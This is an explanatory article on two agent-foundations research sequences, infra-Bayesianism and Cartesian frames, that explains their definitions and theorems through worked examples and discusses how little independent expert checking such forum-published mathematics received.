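# Long mathematical sequences in agency theory and how little outside experts checked them

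## What are these sequences, and what does checking one involve?

Agent foundations is a field that seeks mathematical definitions and theorems about how agents represent the world, learn about it and make decisions. It developed among people working on AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals people intend) who suspected that existing theory describes agents too simply. In AIXI, a standard idealised model devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, the agent is wholly outside its environment, receives observations from it and sends actions back. A real agent is part of the world it acts in. It is smaller than that world, so it cannot hold an exact model of it, and the boundary between the agent and its surroundings is partly a matter of choice. Researchers in agent foundations try to prove theorems about what learning, choice and control mean for such an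 agent.

Most of this work first appeared on the Alignment Forum, a moderated website that the team behind the discussion site LessWrong built and still runs. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) presented the site at its launch on 29 October 2018 as a new hub for technical alignment research. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015 according to the wiki of the EA Forum, a sister site for the effective altruism movement.

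The Forum does select what it carries. *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a 2021 FAQ on the Alignment Forum, says that some 50 to 100 members could post without review and promote other people's posts. Everyone else had to submit work for approval, or post it on LessWrong and hope that a member would promote it. To become a member, a candidate needed several existing members to be excited about their work; a job in alignment research was not enough. This process selects people and suitable topics, but no step requires anyone to read a proof. The founders built it that way because they thought that immediate publication, with readers rating quality as they went, suited a young field better than journals did. They called this distributed rating "peer review", and the quotation marks are theirs.

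### Two sequences from 2020

A sequence is a series of forum posts in which later posts rely on definitions and results from earlier ones. Two sequences from the second half of 2020 are the main cases.

Infra-Bayesianism is the work of Vanessa Kosoy, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, and Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor. Filan (2021), who interviewed Kosoy for a podcast on alignment research, introduced her as a software engineer with more than fifteen years' experience who had turned to alignment about five years earlier. She and Appel posted their introduction on 26 August 2020, after five months of joint work, and the first mathematical posts a day later. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* credits Kosoy with almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel with writing the text and expanding the proof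 sketches. The theory addresses a weakness in Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses that assign probabilities to what will happen, and shifts its confidence among them as evidence comes in. Many guarantees for such learners assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses. This assumption fails for an agent inside a world more complex than itself. Kosoy and Appel therefore let a hypothesis specify only some properties of the environment, assign no probabilities to the rest (economists call this Knightian uncertainty), and judge a policy by its worst case.

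Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, published the twelve posts on Cartesian frames between 22 October and 11 November 2020. (The start date is the first post's timestamp; MIRI's *October 2020 Newsletter* (2020), dated 23 October, describes the sequence as "starting today".) A Cartesian frame is a table in which the rows are an agent's options, the columns are the environment's options and the entries are the resulting worlds. Many such tables fit the same set of possible worlds, each with its own boundary between agent and environment. Other models take observation, control and time as given, but Garrabrant wanted to derive them from the pattern of entries in the table, much as the computer scientist Judea Pearl derives causal structure from patterns in a probability distribution. Garrabrant also had practical motives. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), he wrote that he was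 looking for collaborators and hoped a decent-sized group on the two forums would use the framework as an everyday tool.

### How a sequence differs from a journal paper

Before a journal publishes a mathematics paper, at least one outside reader usually checks some of it for errors. These posts went up without that step, and readers' comments took the place of a referee's report. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism*, an index of posts with their dates, estimated reading times and comment counts, shows how unevenly those comments are spread. The introduction has 62 comments, and the two main mathematical posts of 27 August 2020 have 20 and 7. Appel put the proofs for those two in five further posts, none of which has a comment listed. The site estimates their combined reading time at 153 minutes, but that assumes ordinary prose rather than functional analysis. People may still have read the proofs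 and raised problems under the main posts, or in the group readthrough that the authors organised on a chat server. Referees' reports are usually confidential too, but an editor has seen them, and third parties can infer from publication that they exist.

Not every sequence separates its proofs from its claims. In his first post, Garrabrant put each proof directly beneath its claim, and many of the proofs consist only of the word "Trivial".

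Authors can also change a post after publication. The introduction to infra-Bayesianism now opens with a note in which its authors advise against using the sequence to learn the subject, because the notation is obsolete and they did not write it with teaching in mind. They recommend *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* by Brittany Gelb instead, whose posts date from 2025. An earlier copy of the introduction, by Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, lacks the note. This edit helps readers, but a checker's verdict applies to the text as it stood on the day of the check, so anyone relying on it later has to find out whether the lemma has changed. Journals avoid this problem by fixing a version of record. The Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal that began inviting manuscripts in 2026, promises its authors one, and its scope includes agent foundations. In explaining why the field needs such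 a journal, its founders call the feedback on forums "extremely uneven and illegible" and say that work outside the very most popular often gets no deep expert review. The founders have an interest in promoting the journal, and Kosoy is one of its senior editors.

Journal papers rely mostly on earlier results that other people have already used, but the later posts in a sequence usually rely on the authors' own results, which may be a few days old. Diffractor and Vanessa warned readers to expect "a tower of novel concepts that build on each other", impossible to read in one sitting. A reader who wants to check the decision theory in their second main post must first accept or check the measure theory in the first, and a mistake in an early result can carry through to later ones.

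### Three different checks

Checking one of these sequences can mean several things. A correctness check tests whether the stated theorems follow from the stated definitions. A novelty check examines how the results relate to the existing academic literature. A relevance check tests whether the definitions capture what their author intended and whether the theorems bear on the problem that motivated them.

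An invented theorem shows how these come apart. Suppose an author wants to prove that cautious agents are dependable. She calls an agent cautious if it works out, for each action, the lowest payoff that any possible environment could give, and then takes the action whose lowest payoff is highest. Write u(a, e) for the payoff of action a in environment e. Her theorem is that a cautious agent always receives at least

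v = maxₐ minₑ u(a, e).

Suppose there are two actions and two environments. Action A has a payoff of 3 in the first environment and 5 in the second, while action B has payoffs of 0 and 9. The lowest payoffs are 3 for A and 0 for B, so the agent takes A, and v is 3. The proof takes one line. Since v is the lowest payoff of the chosen action, no environment gives the agent less than v, so the theorem passes the correctness check.

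The theorem fails the novelty check because v is what game theorists call the maximin value, and their textbooks already contain this guarantee. Its relevance depends on which environments the author counts as possible. If we add a third environment, an earthquake in which both actions have a payoff of 0, then the lowest payoff of each action is 0, so v is 0 and the theorem guarantees the cautious agent at least 0. Every other agent has that guarantee too. The proof is still valid, but the result no longer gives any reason to prefer cautious agents to reckless ones, and someone who checked only the proof would find no problem.

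A stronger claim would be that a cautious agent does at least as well as any other agent in every environment. This would be new and very relevant, but it is false, because B yields 9 in the second environment and A yields 5.

Garrabrant, Kosoy and Appel did part of the novelty check on their sequences themselves. Garrabrant told his readers that Cartesian frames are, mathematically, "exactly Chu spaces", which mathematicians already knew, and that he renamed them because interpreting them in terms of agency leads to different questions. Any novelty must therefore be in those questions and their answers, and a checker would need to know what others had proved about Chu spaces. Kosoy and Appel built their theory on imprecise probability, an established field that works with sets of probability distributions, and mentioned a literature search for earlier results on learning without realizability.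 Such a search helps, but people search using the terms they know, so they can miss the same theorem under another name in a neighbouring field.

### Who normally does the checking

In mathematics, the referee is the first to check whether a paper is correct, and does so less thoroughly than outsiders tend to imagine. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen 2023) draws on 95 interviews, 87 of them with journal editors. Most papers get a single referee, who typically spends eight to ten hours on the review, though some interviewees had spent weeks on one paper. Referees seldom read line by line. They look for the steps the argument depends on, work through those, and skip what seems plausible. They rarely find outright errors. More often they find a gap, a step they cannot follow, and ask the author to fill it. Everyone Greiffenhagen interviewed held the author primarily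 responsible for correctness.

At the most prestigious journals, editors ask different people whether a result matters and whether its proofs are correct. Greiffenhagen describes in a companion article how they collect "quick opinions" on a paper's importance before sending it to a referee to check the proofs. Much of the novelty check happens when editors collect these opinions, because a specialist who has seen the theorem before is unlikely to call it important.

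Seminar audiences also test new work, but they mostly follow the ideas and don't check the details. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is the classic example. Nick Katz attended a lecture course in which Andrew Wiles went over his argument, and noticed nothing wrong. Later, as a referee, Katz emailed Wiles one question after another about the text until he reached a step that Wiles could not justify. The flaw was fundamental, and Wiles needed a new idea to repair the proof.

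Errors that survive refereeing usually come to light when someone, often the author, tries to use the result or prove it another way. Greiffenhagen's editors trusted this process a good deal for important papers, but admitted that it does nothing for a paper nobody uses. This is a problem for any theory with few readers, even if its authors are careful.

A proof assistant is software that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. It checks correctness far more strictly than any referee, but translating a proof into that language takes so much work that mathematicians do not do it routinely. The software checks only correctness, so it would accept the cautious-agent theorem whether or not an earthquake occurs. A person would still have to confirm that the formal definitions match the ones in the text.

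No one is specifically responsible for checking relevance. This may do little harm in ordinary pure mathematics, where a theorem about groups is meant to describe only groups as mathematicians define them, but it causes trouble when the definitions stand for something informal. Greiffenhagen cites a study by the sociologist Claude Rosental of how logicians received a theorem about fuzzy logic. They argued less over whether it was correct than over what it demonstrated. "Agent", "observation" and "control" are informal notions of this sort, so a theory of agency can be free of error and still leave its readers divided over what they have learned.

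### Who counts as an outside expert

An outside expert is someone who can judge the mathematics and is independent, meaning that they are not an author and the authors have not trained, supervised or paid them. Both requirements reduce the number of people who qualify. One of Greiffenhagen's editors estimated that even in established branches of mathematics, "maybe five people in the world" can follow some papers in full detail. Fewer people can follow a theory that is a few weeks old and exists only as forum posts.

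Independence matters less for correctness than for the other checks. Some editors accept a technical referee who is close to the author, or whom the author proposed, because a proof either works or does not, but they would not accept the author's close colleague as a judge of importance. Independence still helps with correctness, because mistakes tend to be in the steps that the author considers obvious, and a student who learned the subject from the author probably finds the same steps obvious. For novelty, an outsider knows a different literature. For relevance, people who have spent years building on the basic definitions, or who draw a salary from the project, are unlikely to question those definitions much. The Alignment Journal plans to generally invite no more than one author-suggested reviewer per paper.

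It is not always clear who counts as an outside expert. Garrabrant thanks Appel, among others, for conversations about Cartesian frames. Appel could technically count as an outside expert on that theory, because he did not write it and, as far as the acknowledgements show, did not work under Garrabrant. But he belonged to the same small circle around MIRI, so a sceptic would learn less from his approval than from that of a category theorist who had never heard of MIRI.

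## What does infra-Bayesianism claim, and what must a reader check?

A short construction shows that realizability, the assumption that infra-Bayesianism drops, fails for a learner smaller than its world. For any method that predicts a sequence of bits by giving a probability to each next bit, we can construct a sequence that defeats it. Each bit is 1 if the method gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise, so the method never gives the correct bit a probability above one half. Computing this sequence takes little more computation than running the method, so a world that can contain the learner can probably also contain something that produces the sequence.

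Under guarantees that assume realizability, the learner eventually does almost as well as if it had known the environment from the start. Diffractor and Vanessa point out that learning theorists have classical results without this assumption for several kinds of prediction, but few for reinforcement learning, in which an agent's actions affect what it sees next. Even for a Bayesian who only observes, the best result they found was one by Shalizi that requires the environment to be ergodic (roughly, its long-run averages must settle down).

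### Sets of distributions and the worst case

A hypothesis can specify only some properties of the environment, for example that every other bit is 0. This hypothesis corresponds to the set of all probability distributions over infinite bit sequences in which every other bit is certain to be 0. In its simplest form, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions that is closed (it contains the limits of its members) and convex (it contains every mixture of its members). Neither requirement affects a decision, because a mixture's expected payoff lies between those of the distributions mixed, so adding mixtures never creates a new worst case, and adding a limit can only reach a worst case that other members already approach.

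Within the set the agent assigns no probabilities. It applies the maximin rule of the cautious agent to policies, meaning complete plans for every situation, and picks a policy π that attains

max_π min_e E[U | π, e],

where e ranges over the environments in the set and U is the agent's utility. Kosoy and Appel use the name "Murphy" for whatever picks the environment. In the comments under the introduction they urged readers to treat Murphy as shorthand for the minimum in the formula, because people who picture a real opponent start to confuse hypotheses that the formula keeps apart.

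An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't spend its life preparing for the worst thing imaginable, because it has many hypotheses and puts ordinary probabilities on them. The value of a policy is the average, over hypotheses, of the worst case within each. Diffractor and Vanessa discuss an agent that assigns 95% probability to a gambling game behaving normally and 5% to "anything could happen", including a fatal meteor. Under the second hypothesis every policy has the same value, say 0, so the total is 0.95 times the value in the game, and the meteor doesn't affect which policy is best. A reader objected that a meteor might still leave time for goodbyes, which would make some policies better than others. Diffractor and Vanessa agreed that an agent with no probability estimate for the meteor would spend a lot of time on goodbyes. An agent that gives the meteor a small probability makes only the preparations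 that sacrifice little if no meteor comes, such as calling its parents.

How well an agent can do also depends on whether the hypothesis lets Murphy choose once or repeatedly. If Murphy picks a coin's bias once, at the start, an agent can learn from past flips and do well by betting on the observed frequencies, but if Murphy can pick a new bias for every flip, no betting strategy helps.

Infra-Bayesianism is meant to guarantee a learner a minimum payoff. One of the authors explained the guarantee roughly as follows in a reply to a reader of *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, the second main post. If a class of hypotheses is learnable, in a sense the authors define, then for each hypothesis in the class that the true environment satisfies, a sufficiently patient agent gets at least the payoff it could have guaranteed by knowing from the start that the hypothesis held. An agent that chose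 by the best case would have no such guarantee, which is the authors' main reason for using the worst case. Critics later questioned how much the guarantee is worth.

### Why the agent has to remember the other branch

So far this is close to ordinary imprecise probability, but a problem arises when the agent updates on evidence. Suppose a hypothesis contains two distributions, one that gives an observation probability 0.5 and another that gives it 0.01. If the agent makes that observation and applies Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, both results are full probability distributions, and the agent loses the information that one gave the observation fifty times the probability the other did. Kosoy and Appel therefore skip the last step of Bayes' rule, which scales each distribution back up to a total of 1. This leaves a pair of measures (distributions whose total need not be 1) with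 totals 0.5 and 0.01.

On its own, this makes the problem worse. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the second measure is worth at most 0.01, so the distribution that predicted badly will tend to give the minimum. The agent has dropped the value that this distribution assigned to everything that went unobserved.

A small example in the introduction shows what to put back. The agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and assigns no probabilities to them. COPY gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the coin and 0 otherwise. REVERSE HEADS gives 0.5 on tails, whatever the agent says. On heads, it gives 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads". The agent has four possible plans.

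| Answer on heads | Answer on tails | Expected payoff in COPY | Expected payoff in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" whatever happens. If the coin then lands heads, an agent that forgets the tails branch sees that saying "heads" earns a reward of 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent has no reason to follow its original plan.

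Suppose instead that the agent also counts what it would have received on tails, where it says "tails". That branch had probability one half, so it contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, with a worst case of 0.25. Saying "tails" is worth 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, with a worst case of 0.5. The agent says "tails", as planned, because its worst case is better.

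The two environments need different constants. If the agent added the same number b to both, each answer would have a worst case of b and the tie would remain. So every member of the set must be a pair (m, b), where m is a measure over what can still happen and b is the expected payoff from what did not happen. If m has no negative part and b is at least 0, Kosoy and Appel call the pair an a-measure, short for "affine measure".

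The constants also depend on the agent's plan. If the agent would have answered "heads" had the coin landed tails, the constants are 0 and 0.25, and "heads" is then the better answer when the coin lands heads, by 0.25 to 0. So to update, the agent needs the evidence, its utility function, and its policy in situations that never arose. A Bayesian can update beliefs without the utility function or the policy.

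One reader thought the example proved the opposite, and to explain why, changed what REVERSE HEADS gives for "heads" on heads from 0 to 0.1. The best plan is still "tails" throughout, with a worst case of 0.5 against 0.3 for matching the coin. But an agent that sees heads and ignores the other branch now finds a worst case of 0.1 for "heads" and 0 for "tails", so it abandons the plan. The reader asked why it should follow the plan instead. The authors answered that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule, which also ties present beliefs to earlier ones, and that they define their learning guarantees from the agent's starting point, so an algorithm built to meet those guarantees should stay consistent with that point. A proof can't settle whether the starting point should still matter once the agent has seen heads.

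### Infradistributions and the duality theorem

Given a set H of pairs, the worst-case value of a payoff function f is

E_H(f) = inf (m(f) + b), over all (m, b) in H,

where m(f) is the payoff f added up according to m, and "inf" is the minimum, or the limit that the values approach if no member attains it. Two sets with the same E_H for every f lead to the same decisions, and Kosoy and Appel wanted each such family of sets to have one representative. They chose the largest, which includes every pair that can be added without lowering any worst case.

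Some of the added pairs have negative parts. One example combines a measure of −0.2 on heads with a constant of 0.2. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so this pair is worth 0.2 − 0.2 × f(heads), which is never below 0. Adding it to a member of H gives a pair worth at least as much as the original, so including the new pair leaves every minimum unchanged. An sa-measure ("signed affine measure") is a pair (m, b) in which m may be negative in places, provided that b is at least as large as the total negative amount. In the sets used later, the pairs that determine the worst-case values, called minimal points, must all be a-measures, so the negative parts don't affect those values.

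An infradistribution is a set of sa-measures that meets seven conditions. It is nonempty, closed and convex, and adding any sa-measure to a member gives another member. Its minimal points have no negative part. E_H is uniformly continuous, so small changes in f cause only small changes in E_H(f). E_H(0) = 0 and E_H(1) = 1, which replaces the rule that probabilities add up to 1.

The main theorem of the first main post shows that infradistributions correspond one-to-one with rules h that assign a value to each continuous payoff function and are concave, monotone and uniformly continuous, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. For an ordinary probability distribution, the rule is expected value, which is linear. "Concave" means that the value of an average of two payoffs is at least the average of their values. Suppose all one knows about a coin is that its chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A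 ticket that pays 1 on heads has a worst-case expected value of 0.4, and so does a ticket that pays 1 on tails. Half of each ticket pays 0.5 for certain, but a linear rule that valued each ticket at 0.4 would also value this combination at 0.4.

Kosoy and Appel call this Legendre-Fenchel duality, after the transformation that converts one description into the other. They use it constantly, defining products, updates and mixtures as operations on h, where the formulas resemble those of probability theory, and then working out what the operations do to the sets. They wrote that the three theorems before the duality result had probably appeared in more general form in some paper on convex analysis. They also wrote that they had reached similar ideas themselves before finding the literature on imprecise probability and a book by Shige Peng on nonlinear expectations. They claimed that the constant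 b, the update rule it makes possible, and the connection to reinforcement learning were new.

### Belief functions and the Nirvana trick

An agent that acts needs more than one infradistribution, because what happens depends on its policy. The obvious hypothesis would be a set of environments, but such sets contain differences that nobody could detect. Imagine one environment that always produces outcome 0 and another that always produces outcome 1. Add a third, in which action 0 leads to outcome 0 and action 1 to outcome 1. Whatever the agent does, the third behaves exactly like one of the others. In *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* a hypothesis is therefore a belief function, which maps each policy to the set of a-measures over histories that the policy could produce. (A history is a record of actions and observations.)

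Infra-Bayesianism was also meant to handle problems in which the environment reacts to the agent's policy. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $100 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. A second box always holds $1, and the agent may take the closed box alone or both boxes. Infra-Bayesianism was intended to reproduce the answer of updateless decision theory, which recommends the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance, here taking one box. Plain worst-case reasoning over "full" and "empty" gives the wrong answer. Taking one box yields $100 or $0 and taking both yields $101 or $1, so taking both has the better worst case.

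Their solution is to write each possible prediction into its own environment and add a rule that the agent goes to "Nirvana" and receives infinite reward if it ever acts against the prediction. In the environment that predicts one box, taking one box yields $100 and taking both yields Nirvana. In the other, taking both yields $1 and taking one yields Nirvana. Nirvana's reward is infinite, so it is never the minimum. Taking one box is therefore worth $100 and taking both is worth $1, so the agent takes one.

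The trick fails when the agent has no chance to prove the prediction wrong. In Transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into the $100 box, and the predictor fills it only if it predicts that the agent would take just that box on seeing it full. Suppose the agent would do so, but would take both boxes if the $100 box were empty. If the environment's fixed prediction is "takes both in either case", the box is empty, the agent takes both as predicted, and it leaves with $1. The agent never reaches Nirvana, so its worst case is no better than that of an agent that always takes both. If the predictor has any chance of error, the problem disappears, because the agent will sometimes see a full box and contradict the prediction. To handle a perfect predictor, an extension of the theory uses "surmeasures", which mark some events as possible even though their probability is smaller than any positive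 number.

They classify hypotheses like these as causal, pseudocausal or acausal. A causal hypothesis corresponds to an actual set of environments. A pseudocausal hypothesis contains no Nirvana but becomes causal if Nirvana is added in the right places. Acausal hypotheses, such as Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, need surmeasures for that conversion. Theorems 3.1 and 3.2 establish these conversions, and Theorem 5 establishes dynamic consistency, the property the coin example was about.

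All this requires nine conditions on a belief function. One is that changes to a policy in the very distant future have little effect on the present. This condition permits repeated Newcomb with a predictor that looks 100 rounds ahead, but excludes a predictor that fills the box only for agents who will take one box forever. Several other conditions are complicated only because Nirvana's reward is infinite. In an alternative version, Nirvana pays the ordinary maximum reward of 1 forever. The sequence describes this version as more elegant and closer to learning theory, but it covers fewer decision problems.

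### Which results depend on which

The introduction gives the motivation and the coin example, and the first main post develops sa-measures, infradistributions, the duality theorem and updating, with six theorems and fifteen propositions. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, the second main post, tells readers to read both of these first, and introduces 28 definitions and eleven propositions before its section on decision theory. Two of the five proof posts belong to the first main post and three to the second. The authors call the latter three inessential and "quite difficult".

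A later collection of results by Vanessa and Diffractor lists the first main post as a "mandatory prerequisite". *Proofs Theorems 6 8 Propositions 2 3*, which belongs to another post, shows in a single step that a certain belief function is causal, by citing "Theorem 6". Theorem 6 of the first main post is the analogue of Bayes' rule, but this citation refers to a theorem about infrakernels (the infra-Bayesian version of rules for moving from one state to the next). Theorem numbering restarts with each post, so a checker has to work out which theorem a citation refers to before checking whether that theorem's conditions hold.

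Readers need topology and linear algebra to follow the statements in the first main post, which explains the functional analysis along the way. The proofs also require measure theory for signed measures, convex analysis for the duality theorem, and Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice, to show that minimal points exist. Learnability and regret come from reinforcement learning theory, and *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* devotes a whole part to that subject before it generalises anything. A specialist in convex analysis could check the duality theorem without knowing about Newcomb's problem, but would be poorly placed to judge whether the definition of a learnable hypothesis is sensible.

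### One proposition from statement to proof

The result behind dynamic consistency is short enough to follow completely. Let Z be an event the agent might observe, such as heads. Write f⋆g for the payoff that equals f if Z happens and g if it does not. Before the observation, the agent's worst-case value is E_H(f⋆g). Define

P = E_H(1⋆g) − E_H(0⋆g),

the difference that the best and worst payoffs within Z make to the worst-case value. To update H on Z, keep only the part of each measure m that lies in Z, add to b the value that m assigned to g outside Z, subtract E_H(0⋆g), and divide everything by P. The proposition relates the old values to the new:

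E_H(f⋆g) = E_H(0⋆g) + P × E_H|Z(f).

For the proof, compute the value of f after the update. A pair (m, b) now contributes the value of f inside Z, plus the value of g outside Z, plus b, minus E_H(0⋆g), all divided by P. The first two terms together are m(f⋆g). Taking the minimum over all pairs gives

E_H|Z(f) = [E_H(f⋆g) − E_H(0⋆g)] / P,

which rearranges to the proposition. Since P is positive, and neither P nor E_H(0⋆g) depends on f, whatever is better after the update was better before it. In the coin example E_H(0⋆g) is 0.25 and P is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. After the update "tails" is worth 0.5 and "heads" 0, and the formula returns the original values of 0.5 and 0.25.

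The algebra is correct, but the proof relies on several facts it does not state. For example, it divides by P, which can be 0 even after the agent has seen Z happen. Suppose that in one environment a fair coin flip leads to either Z or a payoff of 1, while in another Z never happens and the payoff is always 0. The second environment makes the worst case 0 whatever the agent does after seeing Z, so P is 0 and the update is undefined. A Bayesian who saw Z would rule out the second environment and continue with the first. Kosoy and Appel accept this failure as their counterpart of conditioning on an event of probability zero, and show that a hypothesis with P = 0 drops out of a broader prior.

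The updated set may also fail to be an infradistribution until one adds limits and further sa-measures, and a reader must check that these additions leave every minimum unchanged. E_H applies only to continuous payoffs, so f⋆g must be continuous. It is continuous when Z is a finite history, but not for every event, and the authors handle the general case by updating on "fuzzy" events with gradual edges.

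Proposition 10 of *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* is the same equation for belief functions, but its proof relies on more supporting claims. If Nirvana can occur outside Z, the value added to b is infinite. The authors therefore first remove the a-measures for which this happens, and a reader must check that nothing important was removed. P now involves a maximum over policies, and its definition uses the claim that a partial policy, which leaves open what the agent does after Z, has the same lowest value as the worst of its completions. That claim depends on how the belief function treats partial and full policies, which several of the nine conditions cover.

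Even the word "closed" needs care, because it depends on what it means for two measures to be near each other. Kosoy and Appel first used the Kantorovich-Rubinstein metric, then replaced it with weak convergence in the first main post. The second main post still refers to the old metric. On a compact space, the two notions agree for measures without negative parts. That post mostly uses such measures, so the change is probably harmless there, but a checker would have to confirm this proof by proof. In their later collection, the choice did matter, and they eventually replaced the whole section on topology because some of the results were wrong or concerned the wrong topology.

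## What do Cartesian frames claim, and what did a computer check establish?

The basic definitions of Cartesian frames use only sets and functions, and the theory needs none of the topology and measure theory that complicate infra-Bayesianism. This makes the definitions much easier to enter into a proof assistant, and a reader can check the first theorems by hand in a few minutes.

Let W be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that gives a world a·e in W for each a in A and e in E. The most basic assumption in *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) is that the agent can freely choose among its options. (Garrabrant (2021) announced this paper as a version that his two coauthors had rewritten for philosophers.) A frame contains no probabilities or payoffs,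 so the theorems are about what an agent could do, not what it will do or ought to do.

### What an agent can ensure, prevent and control

The main example in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* is an agent that decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing whether it will rain.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |

A property of the world is the subset S of W containing the worlds where the property holds. The agent can ensure S if at least one row lies entirely inside S, and can prevent S if at least one row lies entirely outside it. The agent controls S if it can do both.

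Four worlds have 16 subsets. The agent can ensure seven of them: the umbrella row {ur, us}, the other row {nr, ns}, and every larger set that contains one of these rows. It can prevent the complements of these seven sets. It controls only the two sets it can both ensure and prevent, "the agent has an umbrella" and "the agent has no umbrella". It can neither ensure nor prevent rain, since each row has one rainy world and one sunny one. It can ensure staying dry, the set {ur, us, ns}, by taking the umbrella, but it cannot prevent staying dry, because the sun may shine even if it leaves the umbrella at home.

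Cartesian frames use controllable properties where other models use outputs. A model with outputs has to specify whether a speaker's output is the movement of her mouth or the words she speaks. In a Cartesian frame, both are properties she may be able to control, so there is no need to choose between them.

Garrabrant also defines observation in terms of options. An agent can observe S if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, it has an option that amounts to "a₀ if S holds, and a₁ otherwise". In the table above, the agent cannot observe rain because there is no row with the entries ur and ns, which would represent "umbrella if it rains, no umbrella otherwise". If we add that row and the one for the opposite policy, with entries nr and us, rain becomes observable. The agent can then also control whether its umbrella-carrying matches the weather. We could treat carrying the umbrella as the basic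 choice and matching the weather as a policy built on it, or the other way round, and Garrabrant deliberately chose definitions that favour neither view.

### An agent cannot observe what it controls

The first substantial theorem is that if E is nonempty, no property is both observable and controllable.

If S is observable, every column lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it. Suppose some column e did not. Then a₀·e would be outside S for some option a₀, and a₁·e would be inside S for some option a₁. Because S is observable, the agent would also have an option a that amounts to "a₀ if S holds, and a₁ otherwise". If a·e is inside S, it must equal a₀·e, which is outside. If a·e is outside S, it must equal a₁·e, which is inside. Both cases are contradictions.

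Suppose S is also controllable. Then one row lies entirely inside S and another entirely outside it, so every column contains a world in S and a world outside it. If there is at least one column, this contradicts what we just proved.

The theorem is false without that last condition. If the environment has no options, the table has rows but no columns. "Every entry in this row belongs to S" is then true for any S, because there are no entries, and so is "no entry in this row belongs to S". Such an agent controls every property, and by the same reasoning observes every property. This case matters because some operations in later posts can turn ordinary tables into tables without columns, and a proof that applied the theorem to one of those would be wrong. Human readers tend to skip cases like this, but someone has to deal with them before a proof assistant will accept the theorem.

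Garrabrant saw the theorem as a hint of how to derive time, since what an agent can observe seems to come before what it can control. The twelfth post develops this idea with a game of chess. Alice's first move cannot depend on Black's reply, so the reply is not observable in the frame that covers all her moves. It is observable in the frame that treats her first move as part of the environment. Alice controls less and observes more as the game goes on.

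### Morphisms and Chu spaces

Most of the sequence is about relations between frames. The basic one is the morphism. A morphism from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f) for every a in A and f in F.

The function g translates the options of C's agent into options of D's agent, and h translates D's environments back into C's. The equation requires that, for any option in C and environment in D, translating the option into D gives the same world as translating the environment into C.

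Let C be the umbrella table with two rows and D the enlarged table with four. There is a morphism from C to D in which g sends each row to its copy and h sends each kind of weather to itself. There is no morphism from D to C, because g would have to send D's matching policy, which leads only to ur and ns, to a row of C containing only those worlds, and C has no such row. Roughly, a morphism from C to D shows that C's agent can be put in the place of D's. C's agent faces D's environments, and g translates each of its choices into one of D's options.

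With these morphisms, Cartesian frames are Chu spaces, which mathematicians already knew, so Garrabrant could use existing operations. Every frame has a dual, in which agent and environment swap places. He interprets the sum of two frames as an agent that can take any option available to either agent, and their tensor as the two agents working as a team.

These interpretations don't always fit the formulas. Garrabrant (2020), in *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors*, shows this with a prisoner's dilemma between Alice and Bob. Alice gets 2 if both cooperate, 0 if only she does, 3 if only Bob does, and 1 if neither does. An agent who could be either an Alice committed to cooperating or an Alice committed to defecting should be the ordinary Alice, whose table has two columns, one for each of Bob's moves. But the sum of the two committed Alices has four columns.

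| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob copies Alice | Bob does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Alice defects | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

For the last two columns, Bob would have to see Alice's move. The sum includes them because it pairs every column of one table with every column of the other, and nothing in the tables rules these pairs out. Garrabrant therefore defined sub-sums, which can omit columns as long as each of the two original agents can still be recovered. Of the 16 ways to choose from the four columns, seven meet this condition, including Alice's ordinary table. He made a similar change to the tensor. No theorem about sums was wrong, but his small example showed that the definition, though mathematically natural, did not capture what he meant.

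### Subagents and the decomposition theorem

A team is an agent, and so is each of its members. Standard models represent this badly because they divide the world into agents and everything else only once. Garrabrant's definition of a subagent uses an extra frame Z whose "worlds" are the options of the larger agent D. The rows of Z are the subagent's options, and its columns are whatever else helps determine what D does, such as the choices of other members. Once Z has fixed an option for D, D's environment determines the real world. C is a subagent of D if some Z produces C in this way, up to equivalence. Two frames are equivalent if merging duplicate rows and duplicate columns turns them into the same table, apart from labels.

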